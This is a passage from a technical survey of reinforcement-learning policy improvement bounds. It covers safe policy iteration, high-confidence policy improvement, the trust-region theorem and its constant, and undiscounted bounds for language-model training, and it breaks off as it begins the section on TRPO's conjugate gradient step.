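The surrogate objective's error comes entirely from the shift in visited states, so the bound starts from D, the summed absolute difference between d^π' and d^π. The agent's state depends on its previous state and on what it did there, so D has two sources: the difference carried over from the previous step, and the different actions that the policies take from the same state. Carrying a difference forward cannot enlarge it, and discounting multiplies both parts by γ. This gives

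D ≤ γD + γ‖π' − π‖_{1,d^π}, and therefore D ≤ γ/(1−γ) · ‖π' − π‖_{1,d^π},

where ‖π' − π‖_{1,d^π} = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|. This norm is twice the total variation distance between the policies, averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

Suppose the new policy in the two-state example follows the bad candidate (b in X, d in Y) with probability α. The current policy never leaves X, so the norm is 2α and D is at most 18α. The actual shift is only 1.8α. In the modified example, where c keeps the agent in Y, the shift is close to 18α for small α, so the inequality can't be improved without more information about the environment.

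### The bound

Let g(s) again be the new policy's average advantage in state s, and let the span sp(g) be the largest value of g minus the smallest. Metelli and colleagues prove that

J(π') − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^{π_b}(s) g(s) − γ/(1−γ)² · ‖π' − π_b‖_{1,d^{π_b}} · sp(g)/2.

Here π_b is any baseline policy, typically the one that collected the data. When it is the current policy, the first term is the policy advantage divided by 1−γ. The 2013 bound differs only in using ‖π' − π_b‖_∞, the largest value over all states of Σ_a |π'(a|s) − π_b(a|s)|, where the 2021 bound uses the average. With the average, a large change in a state that the agent rarely visits adds little to the penalty.

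Half the span appears because the differences between the two state distributions sum to zero. Adding a constant to g doesn't change the error, so we can shift g until its largest and smallest values are equally far from zero. If a new policy has the same advantage in every state, the penalty is zero because it doesn't matter which states the agent visits.

### One step size for all states

Unique-parameter safe policy iteration (USPI) mixes a candidate π̄ into the current policy with the same α in every state. From here on, 𝔸 is the candidate's policy advantage, g its average advantage in each state, and Δ = ‖π̄ − π‖_{1,d^π} its distance from the current policy. Mixing multiplies all three by α, so the bound becomes

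J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α𝔸/(1−γ) − α² · γΔ sp(g) / (2(1−γ)²).

This is a parabola, as in CPI, and its peak is at

α* = (1−γ)𝔸 / (γΔ sp(g)), where the guaranteed gain is 𝔸² / (2γΔ sp(g)).

USPI switches fully to the candidate when α* is at least 1, that is, when (1−γ)𝔸 ≥ γΔ sp(g). This happens either because the two policies agree in most of the states the agent visits or because the candidate's advantage is nearly the same everywhere. CPI's formula replaces Δ sp(g) with its largest possible value, 4/(1−γ) for rewards between 0 and 1, and its step can never exceed (1−γ)/4, which is 0.025 at γ = 0.9.

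Suppose the candidate in the two-state example is the greedy policy, which takes b in X and c in Y and is optimal. Then 𝔸 is 0.5, Δ is 2 and sp(g) is 0.5. USPI's first step is 0.056, compared with 0.00125 for CPI. As the mixture moves towards the candidate, Δ and sp(g) both shrink, so α* grows. Each round covers 1/18 of the original distance, and in round 18 α* reaches 1 and USPI arrives at the optimal policy. CPI's step shrinks as 𝔸 does, and it needs about 270,000 rounds to cover 99 per cent of the distance.

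Metelli and colleagues prove that USPI with greedy candidates reaches the optimum after finitely many rounds, while CPI only approaches it. They assume that every policy visits every state with positive probability and that the optimal policy is unique.

"Safe Policy Iteration" compares its bounds with the simplified bound that CPI uses to set its step size. Kakade and Langford's original theorem can still be stronger than the USPI bound. For the bad candidate, the theorem guarantees a gain of up to 0.095, while the USPI bound guarantees 0.069.

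### A step size for each state and action

A single α moves the policy towards the candidate in every state, including those where the candidate is worse. Per-state safe policy iteration (SSPI), the other 2013 scheme, gives each state its own α(s). Pirotta and colleagues called it multiple-parameter safe policy improvement.

The tight bound has no simple maximum over so many step sizes, so SSPI maximises a looser one:

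J(π') − J(π) ≥ 𝔸_π(π')/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ)² · ‖π' − π‖_∞² · ‖Q^π‖_∞/2,

where ‖Q^π‖_∞ is the largest action value. Here the penalty depends only on the largest change in any state. Once one state has changed by an amount Υ, every other state can change by as much at no extra cost. SSPI therefore sets α(s) to zero wherever the candidate has no positive advantage, and elsewhere moves each state towards the candidate until it has changed by Υ or reached the candidate. States already within Υ of the candidate take the full greedy step. The only unknown left is Υ, and the algorithm finds the best value by sorting the states by their distance from the candidate and checking the points at which each one reaches it.

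The 2021 paper adds per-state-action safe policy iteration (SASPI), which also chooses how to divide the allowed change Υ among the actions in a state. It moves up to Υ/2 of probability from the actions with the lowest values to those with the highest. An action makes its full greedy change when Υ allows it, even if other actions in the same state do not. With a greedy candidate, SASPI's update maximises the looser bound over all possible policies. With only two actions, there is no choice to make within a state, so SASPI is identical to SSPI.

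All three schemes guarantee at least as much improvement per round as CPI's formula. However, SSPI and SASPI use a looser bound, which can reduce their guaranteed improvement by more than their flexibility increases it. The table gives the first step towards the greedy policy in the two-state example, where a full step would raise the return by 2.63.

| Rule | What the penalty uses | First α | Guaranteed gain |
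|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | Largest possible reward | 0.00125 | 0.003 |
| USPI | Average distance and span | 0.056 | 0.139 |
| SSPI and SASPI | Largest distance and largest action value | 0.0025 | 0.006 |

Metelli and colleagues found the same order on a chain walk, a row of states in which the agent chooses to go left or right and moves the other way with probability 0.1. Two states, each a quarter of the way in from an end, give a reward of 1. With 50 states, γ = 0.9 and exact values, policy iteration needed one round and USPI needed 44. SSPI and SASPI needed more than 100, and a version of USPI restricted to the looser bound took almost 300, so separate step sizes do help when the bound is the same. CPI was slower than all of them, both here and across chains of 10, 20 and 50 states with three discount factors and ten random starting policies each.

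### When the advantage is an estimate

In most problems the algorithm has to estimate 𝔸 from sampled runs. Suppose the estimate 𝔸̂ is within ε/(1−γ) of the true value. As in CPI, the algorithm subtracts the possible error and puts 𝔸̂ − ε/(1−γ) into the bound. Largest values over all states are hard to estimate, so Metelli and colleagues also replace ‖Q^π‖_∞ with its upper limit 1/(1−γ), for rewards between 0 and 1. The step size becomes

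α* = (1−γ)² (𝔸̂ − ε/(1−γ)) / (γ‖π̄ − π‖_∞²), capped at 1,

and below the cap the guaranteed gain is (1−γ)(𝔸̂ − ε/(1−γ))² / (2γ‖π̄ − π‖_∞²). If the possible error is half the estimated advantage, the step is half as large as without error and the guaranteed gain a quarter. When the error is as large as the estimate, the algorithm stops.

The guarantee now holds only with high probability, as it does for CPI. For a failure probability of at most δ in a single update, the estimate needs (16/9ε²) ln(2/δ) runs of log_γ(ε/12) steps each, both rounded up. To keep the total failure probability to about δ over I updates, the algorithm can allow δ/I for each one. If the number of updates is unlimited, it can allow 0.61δ/i² at update i.

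Even with two states, the estimate takes 10,493 runs of 59 steps, or about 620,000 steps, for the greedy candidate with ε = 0.025 and δ = 0.05. If 𝔸̂ equals the true value of 0.5, the step size is 0.0007 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0009, compared with a return of 5.

### Sampled chain walks and Blackjack

Metelli and colleagues ran the schemes with the prescribed numbers of samples only on a four-state chain, with δ = 0.1 and ten runs per setting.

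| γ | ε | CPI: rounds, return | USPI: rounds, return | SSPI: rounds, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 262, 1.59 | 16.5, 1.60 | 15, 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 82, 1.27 | 21, 1.29 | 28, 1.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 416, 2.14 | 47, 2.16 | 43, 2.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.125 | 119, 1.47 | 49, 1.49 | 249, 2.57 |

SSPI reached the optimum in every setting, while CPI and USPI stopped before reaching it because their estimated advantage fell below the stopping threshold. But SSPI estimates an advantage in every state, so it took about 13.3 million steps per round at ε = 0.05, compared with 1.9 million for the other two. The totals in the first row of the table are about 200 million steps for SSPI, 32 million for USPI and 507 million for CPI.

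For harder problems the prescribed sample sizes were impractical. The remaining experiments used far fewer samples, so they test whether cautious steps help but are not covered by the guarantee. One used a four-state chain with a fitted value function, on which approximate policy iteration oscillates between two poor policies. USPI and SSPI both reached the optimum. CPI with a constant step of 0.5 also reached it, very quickly, but the researchers had to try several values to find that step size.

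The Blackjack experiment had 260 states, each defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that counts as 11. The player could hit, stand or double, whereas Pirotta and colleagues had used a simpler version without doubling. The candidates were three fixed policies. Metelli and colleagues lowered γ to 0.8 because the penalty would otherwise have made the steps too small. Each round used 1,000 runs of up to 100 steps to choose the candidate. Over five repetitions, approximate policy iteration cycled among the three policies, CPI and USPI settled on a mixture of them, and SSPI and SASPI improved faster and ended with better policies.

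Much of SSPI's advantage comes from the experiment's design. SSPI sets a separate step size in each state, so it can follow one candidate policy in some states and another elsewhere. CPI and USPI use the same step size in every state, so they would have needed a list of about 10^73 candidates to have the same choice.

### Step size and batch size in policy gradients

Policy gradient methods can choose their step size in the same way. Let θ be the parameters of the policy and L an upper limit on how sharply the return curves as θ changes. For common families such as Gaussian and softmax policies, a limit follows from the discount factor, the largest reward and a few constants of the family. Any change of the parameters from θ to θ + x then satisfies

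J(θ + x) ≥ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·x − (L/2)‖x‖².

The algorithm estimates the gradient as v from a batch of N runs. Suppose that, with high probability, v is within distance e of the true gradient. A step x = αv then gains at least α(‖v‖² − e‖v‖) − (L/2)α²‖v‖². The step size α = (1 − e/‖v‖)/L maximizes this bound and guarantees a gain of (‖v‖ − e)²/(2L).

Increasing the batch size N reduces e, roughly as c/√N for some constant c, and so allows a larger step, but the guaranteed gain per run is highest when e is half the length of v. The step size is then 1/(2L), the batch has N = 4c²/‖v‖² runs, and the guaranteed gain is ‖v‖²/(8L). Since v depends on the batch, the algorithm keeps collecting runs until the error is small enough, with a confidence level that accounts for the repeated checks.

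If the gradient halves, the batch has to be four times as large. In Kakade and Langford's corridor, where the gradient is almost zero at the start, such an algorithm would never make the policy worse, but it would collect runs almost indefinitely before its first update.

### Guarantees with a fitted value function

Metelli and colleagues' sample sizes assume a table with an entry for every state and action. A fitted value function can have errors that more data does not correct. Conservative reliable policy iteration, the 2025 method of Eshwar and colleagues, guards against such errors with a condition on the estimate that the algorithm can check.

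Let f be an estimate of the action values of the current policy μ. Let T_μ f be the estimate after one step of lookahead, which is the actual reward for that step plus the discounted f-value of what follows under μ. The condition is that T_μ f ≥ f for every state and action. Looking further ahead then never lowers the estimate, and since repeated lookahead converges to the true values Q^μ, f can't exceed Q^μ.

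The algorithm picks the function farthest from the previous estimate among those in the class that satisfy the condition and are nowhere below that estimate. A solution always exists, because the previous estimate still satisfies the condition after the policy update. The only assumptions are that the function class is closed, meaning it contains the limits of its sequences, and that the first estimate satisfies the condition. A constant equal to the lowest reward divided by 1−γ always satisfies it.

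The policy update uses the same kind of bound as USPI, with an average advantage multiplied by α and a penalty in α² that contains a distance and a span, both computed with f in place of the true values. The bound also includes the average of T_μ f − f over the starting distribution, which the condition makes non-negative. Besides the guaranteed gain over f, Eshwar and colleagues show that after k rounds the shortfall from the optimum approaches a limiting value, which need not be zero, at a rate of about 1/k, up to a small error. For the version of the method with greedy updates, the final policy's values are within ‖Tf − f‖_∞/(1−γ) of optimal, where T is lookahead with the best action and f is the final estimate. With γ = 0.9, this bound is ten times the largest difference between Tf and f.

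This guarantee requires one inequality to hold for every state and action, and checking them all exactly requires a model of the environment. The inventory and chain-walk tests had few enough states for this. Eshwar and colleagues also tried neural-network versions on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These matched or beat standard methods. Their value estimates often rose almost monotonically and were frequently below the measured returns, whereas the theorem guarantees that the estimate never exceeds the true values.

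### Testing a candidate on held-out data

Another approach tests the candidate policy directly, regardless of its distance from the current policy. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a minimum return and a failure probability δ. Their algorithm either proposes a policy or reports that it found none, and the probability that it proposes a policy whose return is below the minimum is at most δ.

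The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded runs to search for one promising candidate policy and the rest to test it. A search over many policies will favour those that happened to look good on the data it used. Testing only one candidate on unused data avoids this problem.

The test estimates the candidate's return without running it. It weights each recorded return by the probability that the candidate would take the recorded actions, divided by the same probability for the policy that produced the run. This weight is the product of one ratio per action, so a candidate that is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions gives that run a weight of 1,024. A few runs can therefore dominate the average. Thomas and colleagues compute a lower confidence limit from the weighted returns in three ways. A concentration inequality requires no assumption about their distribution but gives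 a very conservative limit. A t-test assumes that their average is roughly normally distributed. A bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, gives the tightest limits, but its error rate can exceed δ.

On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the algorithm needed 900 runs to approve a better policy when it used the concentration inequality. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy, with the limit chosen by cross-validation, reduced this to 400. With the bootstrap, the algorithm could approve improvements after as few as 50 runs. With δ at 5 per cent, the measured rate of wrongly approved policies was below 0.6 per cent on Mountain Car, and zero on a small gridworld and on an advertising problem built from a large company's data.

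On the gridworld, CPI needed more runs to make a single change than the roughly 1,400 in the whole experiment. Thomas and colleagues remark that its analysis was meant to show how the method scales to larger problems, "not a practical guarantee of safety". They cite Kakade's 2003 thesis, which gives the number of runs before each update only up to an unspecified constant. Later work on safe policy iteration supplies the constants, which partly answers this criticism. But that work needed 620,000 steps to guarantee a gain of 0.0009 in a two-state problem, which supports their doubts about how practical such guarantees are.

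The held-out test in these experiments compared each new policy with the initial policy's estimated return, so a later policy could pass despite being worse than an earlier one. Each proposal also has its own chance of error, and these chances add up. To save data, the version that Thomas and colleagues ran reuses test runs that have already influenced the choice of policy. This weakens the guarantee in theory, but the measured error rates stayed low. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reports the same reliability guarantees with several orders of magnitude less data when the algorithm can exploit parametric structure in the environment.

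## The trust-region lower bound for arbitrary policies

The bound behind safe policy iteration holds for any pair of policies, but its algorithms, like conservative policy iteration, still update the current policy by mixing in a candidate. A training step on a neural network policy instead adjusts the weights, which raises some action probabilities and lowers others by different amounts in different states. A mixture of two networks is generally not a network of the same kind.

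Schulman and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers any change of policy. Their theorem replaces the mixing rate of conservative policy iteration with a distance between the old and new policies. Eleven years later, the theorem is still a common starting point. For example, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, begins its theory with it.

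### The theorem and its proof

Let α be the largest total variation distance between π and π' in any state, and let ε be the largest absolute advantage |A^π(s,a)| of any action in any state. Then

J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − 4εγα²/(1−γ)².

In Kakade and Langford's theorem, ε is the candidate's largest average advantage in any state. Here it is the largest advantage of any single action, so it depends only on the current policy.

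The proof couples the two policies by drawing an action a from π and an action a' from π' jointly in each state, so that they differ with probability at most α. Let g(s) be the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s. The old policy's advantages average to zero, so g(s) is the average of A^π(s,a') − A^π(s,a). This difference is zero when the two actions agree and at most 2ε in absolute value otherwise. Hence |g(s)| ≤ 2αε in every state.

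Now let two agents start in the same state and share all their random numbers, one following π and the other π'. They stay in the same states until their actions first differ, and the chance that this has not happened before time t is at least (1−α)^t. The average of g(s_t) can therefore differ between the agents only because of runs in which they have already disagreed. In those runs each agent's average lies between −2αε and 2αε, so

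|E[g(s_t) under π'] − E[g(s_t) under π]| ≤ 4αε · (1 − (1−α)^t).

By the performance difference lemma, J(π') − J(π) is the discounted sum of g along the new policy's path. The surrogate uses the same sum along the old policy's path. Adding up the differences gives

|J(π') − L_π(π')| ≤ 4αε Σ_t γ^t (1 − (1−α)^t) = 4α²γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))) ≤ 4α²γε/(1−γ)².

As in conservative policy iteration, the penalty is quadratic because the surrogate is wrong only when the new policy departs from π more than once. The advantage of an action already includes every later effect of a single departure.

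Schulman and colleagues also give a proof that does not use coupling. They expand the new return in powers of the change in the state-to-state transition matrix. The first-order term is exactly the surrogate's gain. The change appears twice in the remainder, and each appearance contributes a factor of at most 2α, which again gives 4α².

### Why the constant is 4

Some later papers print a different constant. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem with the same definitions but with a 2 in place of the 4. A small counterexample shows that the 2 is wrong.

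The problem has two states, M and N, and the agent starts in M. In M, the current policy chooses with equal probability between two actions that keep the agent there, one with reward +1 and one with reward −1. A third action, which the current policy never takes, has reward +1 and moves the agent permanently to N. In N, the policy again chooses with equal probability between an action with reward +1 and one with reward −1. Its expected reward is zero in both states, so both state values are zero, every action's advantage equals its reward, and ε is 1.

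The new policy shifts probability α from the −1 action to the third action in M, and from the +1 action to the −1 action in N, so its average advantage is 2α in M and −2α in N. An agent that follows the old policy never leaves M, while one that follows the new policy is still there at time t with probability (1−α)^t. The new policy's average advantage at time t therefore differs between the two state distributions by exactly 4α(1−(1−α)^t), the largest gap that the proof allows.

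With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.2, the true gain is 0.167, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.164. Replacing the constant 4 in the penalty with 2 would raise the guarantee to 0.182, which is more than the true gain. As α shrinks, the gap between the predicted and true gains approaches 4α²γε/(1−γ)², so no constant below 4 works for all problems.

A factor of 2 is correct in two related results. The first is Kakade and Langford's bound for mixtures, where ε is the candidate policy's average advantage and mixing scales that advantage by α. The second is the KL form of the 2015 theorem, if it is derived with the sharp version of Pinsker's inequality.

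### The KL form and the improvement argument

Schulman and colleagues use the weaker inequality D_TV² ≤ D_KL. If D_KL^max(π,π') is the largest value of D_KL(π‖π') in any state, the theorem becomes

J(π') ≥ L_π(π') − C · D_KL^max(π,π'), with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

Call the right-hand side M_π(π'). It has two properties. It never exceeds J(π'), by the theorem. It equals J(π) when π' = π, because then the surrogate equals J(π) and the divergence is zero. If π_new maximises M_π, then

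J(π_new) ≥ M_π(π_new) ≥ M_π(π) = J(π).

So repeating the step produces a sequence of policies whose returns never decrease. This is an example of minorization-maximization, which builds a function that lies below the objective and touches it at the current point, maximises that function, and repeats from the new point. Expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting statistical models with hidden variables, works the same way.

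The argument holds for any policy π' with M_π(π') ≥ J(π), so the maximisation need not be exact. The search can also be limited to policies that one network can represent, because the current policy is among them. The argument does require exact advantages, the largest divergence over all states, and a finite ε.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, so the total variation penalty is 39,600α². A policy at total variation distance α has an average advantage of at most 2α in any state, so its surrogate gain is at most 2α/(1−γ) = 200α. The gain can exceed the penalty only if α is below about 0.005, and the largest improvement the bound can guarantee for any update is about 0.25. An agent that chooses evenly between two actions could shift its probabilities to at most about 50.5 and 49.5 per cent with a guaranteed improvement.

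The KL form is stricter still. A change of 0.01 nats can raise the surrogate by at most 14, but its penalty is 396. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical coefficient would make steps very small, and their practical algorithm limits the divergence instead of penalising it.

### Averaging the divergence over states

The maximum in α has the same drawback as in the 2013 bound for safe policy iteration: a single rarely visited state can set the penalty for the whole update. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, and then Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced it with an average over the states that the current policy visits:

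J(π') − J(π) ≥ 𝔸_π(π')/(1−γ) − 2γε'/(1−γ)² · Σ_s d^π(s) D_TV(π'‖π)[s].

Here ε' is the largest absolute value of g(s), the new policy's average advantage in a state.

The proof writes the average of g over d^π' in the performance difference lemma as its average over d^π plus a correction for the difference between the two distributions. The correction is at most ε' times their summed absolute difference. By the argument behind safe policy iteration, that sum is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies. The 2021 bound for safe policy iteration has the same form, with half the span of g in place of ε'.

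The 2015 theorem follows from the 2017 bound. The coupling argument gave ε' ≤ 2αε, and the average distance is at most α, so the 2017 penalty is at most 2γ · 2αε · α/(1−γ)² = 4εγα²/(1−γ)². This is the 2015 penalty, including the constant 4, so the 2017 penalty is never larger than the 2015 one.

Achiam and colleagues prove the theorem for any function f of the state, not only the old policy's value function. The reward plus the discounted value of f at the next state, minus f at the current state, replaces the advantage. ε' becomes the largest absolute value, over all states, of this quantity's average under the new policy. If f is the new policy's own value function, the penalty is zero and the bound is exact. Computing that function for every candidate policy is impractical, but this case shows that the penalty reflects how far the old policy's values are from the new policy's.

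The same formula with a plus sign is an upper bound on the change. Achiam and colleagues use it to limit how much an update can raise a second quantity, such as a safety cost, while the agent maximises its reward.

If an estimate Â replaces A^π, Achiam shows that the penalty in each state grows by 2c(s) times the total variation distance, where c(s) is the estimate's largest error over the actions in that state. The error from shifted states shrinks with the square of the step size, but this new term shrinks only linearly, as the gain does, so a smaller step cannot compensate for a poor estimate. In the two-state example from earlier sections, action b is better than a by 0.5 in state X. An error of 0.25 in each estimate could account for the whole difference, and the bound then guarantees no improvement at any step size.

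### What the bounds certify on the two-state example

Mixing the bad candidate (b in X, d in Y) into the current policy at rate α raises the surrogate by 5α and changes the true return by 5α − 9α². All the bounds have the same gain term, 5α, but different penalties.

| Bound | Penalty | Best α | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 theorem, KL form | −180 ln(1−α) | none | 0 |
| 2015 theorem, TV form | 180α² | 0.014 | 0.035 |
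| 2017 theorem, TV form | 90α² | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Mixture theorem of 2002 | 9α²/(0.1+0.9α) | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| True change | 9α² | 0.278 | 0.694 |

The 2002 theorem is the strongest of the four because it uses the fact that the new policy is a mixture. The 2017 theorem gives the same 0.069 as safe policy iteration because the candidate's advantages in X and Y are equal and opposite, so half the span equals ε'.

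The KL form fails because the current policy is deterministic. It always plays a in X, and the new policy plays a with probability 1−α, so the divergence is −ln(1−α), or about α for small steps. The penalty of at least 180α always exceeds the gain of 5α. An algorithm that maximises the KL-penalised surrogate would satisfy the theorem's guarantee that the return never falls, but it would stay at the current policy forever, with a return of 5 when the best possible is 7.63.

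Policies that give every action some probability avoid this trap, but they can still change slowly. If the current policy in X plays b with probability 0.01, the KL penalty is quadratic for very small changes, and the best certified step raises that probability only to about 0.0103.

Achiam and colleagues state the KL version of their theorem with the new policy first, D_KL(π'‖π), which is infinite here because π never plays b. Pinsker's inequality holds in either direction, so the order can be reversed, and the theorem then does certify a small step, of about 0.003, with a gain of about 0.005. This works because ε' also shrinks with α, whereas ε in the 2015 theorem is fixed.

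### Discount factors close to 1

Multiplying both sides of a bound by 1−γ turns the return into a reward per step, so that returns at different discount factors can be compared. As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches the difference in long-run average reward between the two policies, which is finite, and the policy advantage on the right also stays finite. The penalty, however, keeps a factor of 1/(1−γ) and grows without limit. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, and Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, point out that the 2015 and 2017 bounds therefore fall to minus infinity for any fixed change of policy.

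With ε = 1, the coefficient C is 360 at γ = 0.9, 39,600 at 0.99 and 159,200 at 0.995. The bound therefore weakens as γ approaches 1, yet Dai and Gluzman note that trust-region algorithms perform best with γ close to 1, and that the best-known experiments used 0.99 and 0.995.

The problem comes from assuming, as the 2002 proof does, that an agent never returns to the old path once it has left, so only discounting limits the damage. In most environments, though, the agent's earlier position soon stops affecting where it is.

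Dai and Gluzman build this into the bound. They treat discounting as a random restart, in which the agent returns to its starting distribution with probability 1−γ at each step. The discounted state distribution is then the long-run distribution of an ordinary process, and existing theory describes how such a distribution responds to small changes. Their bound is

J(π') − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · [ 𝔸_π(π') − 2γε'τ · Σ_s d^π(s) D_TV(π'‖π)[s] ].

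The new quantity τ is an ergodicity coefficient. It is the largest total discounted disturbance, summed over all later steps, that a one-unit disturbance to the state distribution can cause under the new policy. It is at most 1/(1−γ), the value that recovers the 2017 theorem, and can be far smaller.

In the two-state example, the mixed policy puts the agent in X at the next step with probability 1−α, whether it is now in X or in Y. A disturbance therefore lasts one step, so τ is 1 and the guaranteed gain is 5α − 9α², which equals the true change. In the modified problem, where c keeps the agent in Y, τ is 1/(0.1+0.9α), and the formula again gives the exact change. So τ distinguishes the two problems, which the earlier bounds could not do. At γ = 0.99, the 2017 theorem's best step in the original example falls to 0.0025, while the step under Dai and Gluzman's bound stays near 0.25.

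However, τ depends on how the environment responds to the new policy, which the agent has not yet run. Dai and Gluzman prove that no smaller coefficient can replace τ. They also give upper bounds on it, but computing these requires knowing the transition probabilities.

Zhang and Ross work directly with the average reward and use Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution. The constant does not depend on where the agent starts. In a two-state process that switches with probability p in one direction and q in the other, it equals 1 + 1/(p+q), which is 6 if both probabilities are 0.1 and 501 if both are 0.001. Their penalty is proportional to the constant minus one, so it is a hundred times larger in the slower process.

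Zhang and Ross's bound stays finite, and maximising it gives a sequence of policies whose average reward never falls. But its penalty uses the largest value of Kemeny's constant over all policies, so a single policy that rarely changes state increases the penalty for every update. Their main theorem also requires every policy to reach every state, which rules out the two-state example. They say the penalty is impractical to calculate in large problems, and they turn the bound into a trust-region algorithm, which clearly outperformed the discounted version on the hardest simulated robots they tried. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, derives a related bound from how well the process mixes in the worst case, and uses it for problems with limits on average costs.

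### Undiscounted bounds for text generation

Language models need a different version of the bound. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward R(y) often arrives only when the response y is complete. Qi and colleagues treat this as a task with at most T steps and no discounting (γ = 1), which makes the 1/(1−γ) in the 2015 theorem infinite.

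They start from an exact formula. Let ρ_t be the new policy's probability of token t divided by the old policy's. Averaging over responses that the old policy writes,

J(π') − J(π) = E[ R(y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ] − Δ,

Δ = E[ R(y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1)(1 − ρ_{t+1} ρ_{t+2} ⋯ ρ_T) ].

The average before Δ is the surrogate's gain, and Δ is the surrogate's error. A term in Δ is non-zero only if the policies differ at token t and again at a later token, so, as before, an error requires two departures.

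To limit Δ, let ξ be the largest absolute reward and TV the largest total variation distance at any token. The average size of ρ_t − 1 is at most 2TV. The average size of the last bracket is twice the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response, which is at most (T−t)TV. So Δ is at most 4ξTV² Σ_t (T−t), and

J(π') − J(π) ≥ E[ R(y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ] − 2ξT(T−1)·TV².

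The response has T(T−1)/2 pairs of positions, and each pair contributes 4ξTV². The discounted theorem has the same structure, since γ/(1−γ)² = Σ_t tγ^t is the discounted number of pairs. The proof by Qi and colleagues therefore gives the factor of 4 that is missing from their statement of the 2015 theorem.

With T = 1,000, ξ = 1 and TV = 0.001, the penalty is about 2, twice the range of a reward between 0 and 1. The surrogate's gain is at most T·TV = 1, because moving a fraction TV of the probability to better tokens at each position raises the expected reward by at most TV per position. The bound can certify an improvement only if TV is below about 0.0005 at every token.

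Subtracting ½ from every reward halves ξ without changing the difference in returns or the surrogate's gain. This raises the limit on TV to about 0.001, but the limit is still inversely proportional to the length of the response.

For longer responses or larger updates, Qi and colleagues offer a penalty that does not contain T²:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ E[ R(y) Σ_t (ρ_t − 1) ] − 4ξD̄,

where D̄ is the total variation distance summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses. They get it by replacing the distance over the rest of the response with its maximum value, 1. They describe this form as tighter for long responses, and it is, once TV exceeds about 2/T.

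However, the bound can never certify an improvement. The surrogate's gain is at most 2ξD̄, so the right-hand side is at most −2ξD̄. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the same limit on harm, or a better one, without any surrogate. It bounds the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole responses by D̄, so the return cannot fall by more than 2ξD̄.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same T² penalty for rewards between 0 and 1, then tighten it. At 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the T² penalty is 1,677. Their improvements use the fact that KL divergences add up along a response, so the total after t−1 tokens is at most (t−1) times the per-token limit. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on total variation distance that grows only with the square root of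 t, which reduces the penalty to 35.

If the divergence is concentrated in a few tokens, the total for the whole response is much smaller than the per-token limit times the length. Li and colleagues give an example with a total of 0.01 nats, where the per-token limit would allow 0.41. The penalty then falls to 8.2. With measured total variation distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole response, the penalty is 4.1.

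They present this as the first non-vacuous guarantee for long responses, but 4.1 is still four times the range of the reward. The guarantee also depends on the largest divergence at any token, which sampling may miss. As they point out, a context that occurs with probability p can have a divergence of 1 nat while the average total divergence for the response is only p.

The distance over whole responses is more informative in this example. If it is 0.05, a return between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 0.05. Certifying an improvement through the surrogate would require a predicted gain above 4.1, more than eighty times the largest possible gain.

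## What practical trust-region algorithms keep of the guarantee

No widely used algorithm takes steps as small as these bounds require. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues built on their theorem, keeps the surrogate objective and a limit on the KL divergence but does not guarantee improvement. Its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also drops the explicit limit. Both still often raise the return steadily, and experiments since 2018 have tried to find out how much of this comes from limiting the step.

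### From the theorem to TRPO

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge three departures from their theorem. One is that TRPO replaces the penalty on the largest KL divergence in any state with a hard limit δ, because the theorem's penalty coefficient C makes the steps tiny and a smaller coefficient proved hard to choose robustly. With δ = 0.01, an agent that chooses evenly between two actions can shift to about 57 and 43 per cent in one update, whereas the theorem's limit, at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, is about 50.5 and 49.5 per cent.

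TRPO also limits the average divergence over the states the agent visits, because a separate constraint for every state would make the problem intractable. The policy can therefore change by a full nat in a state that accounts for 1 per cent of visits, if it stays the same in the other states. That is enough to shift the probabilities of two actions from 50 per cent each to 96.5 and 3.5 per cent.

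TRPO treats its estimated advantages as exact. Schulman and colleagues say they do this for simplicity and that Kakade and Langford's treatment of estimation error would carry over. But conservative policy iteration stops when the estimated policy advantage is too small to trust, and TRPO has no such test.

Each update then solves this problem:

maximise Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π'(a|s) A^π(s,a), subject to Σ_s d^π(s) D_KL(π‖π')[s] ≤ δ.

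The agent estimates both sums from the states it visited. For the inner sum of the first one, it averages over the actions it took, weighting each by the ratio ρ = π'(a|s)/π(a|s).

### Conjugate gradient and line search

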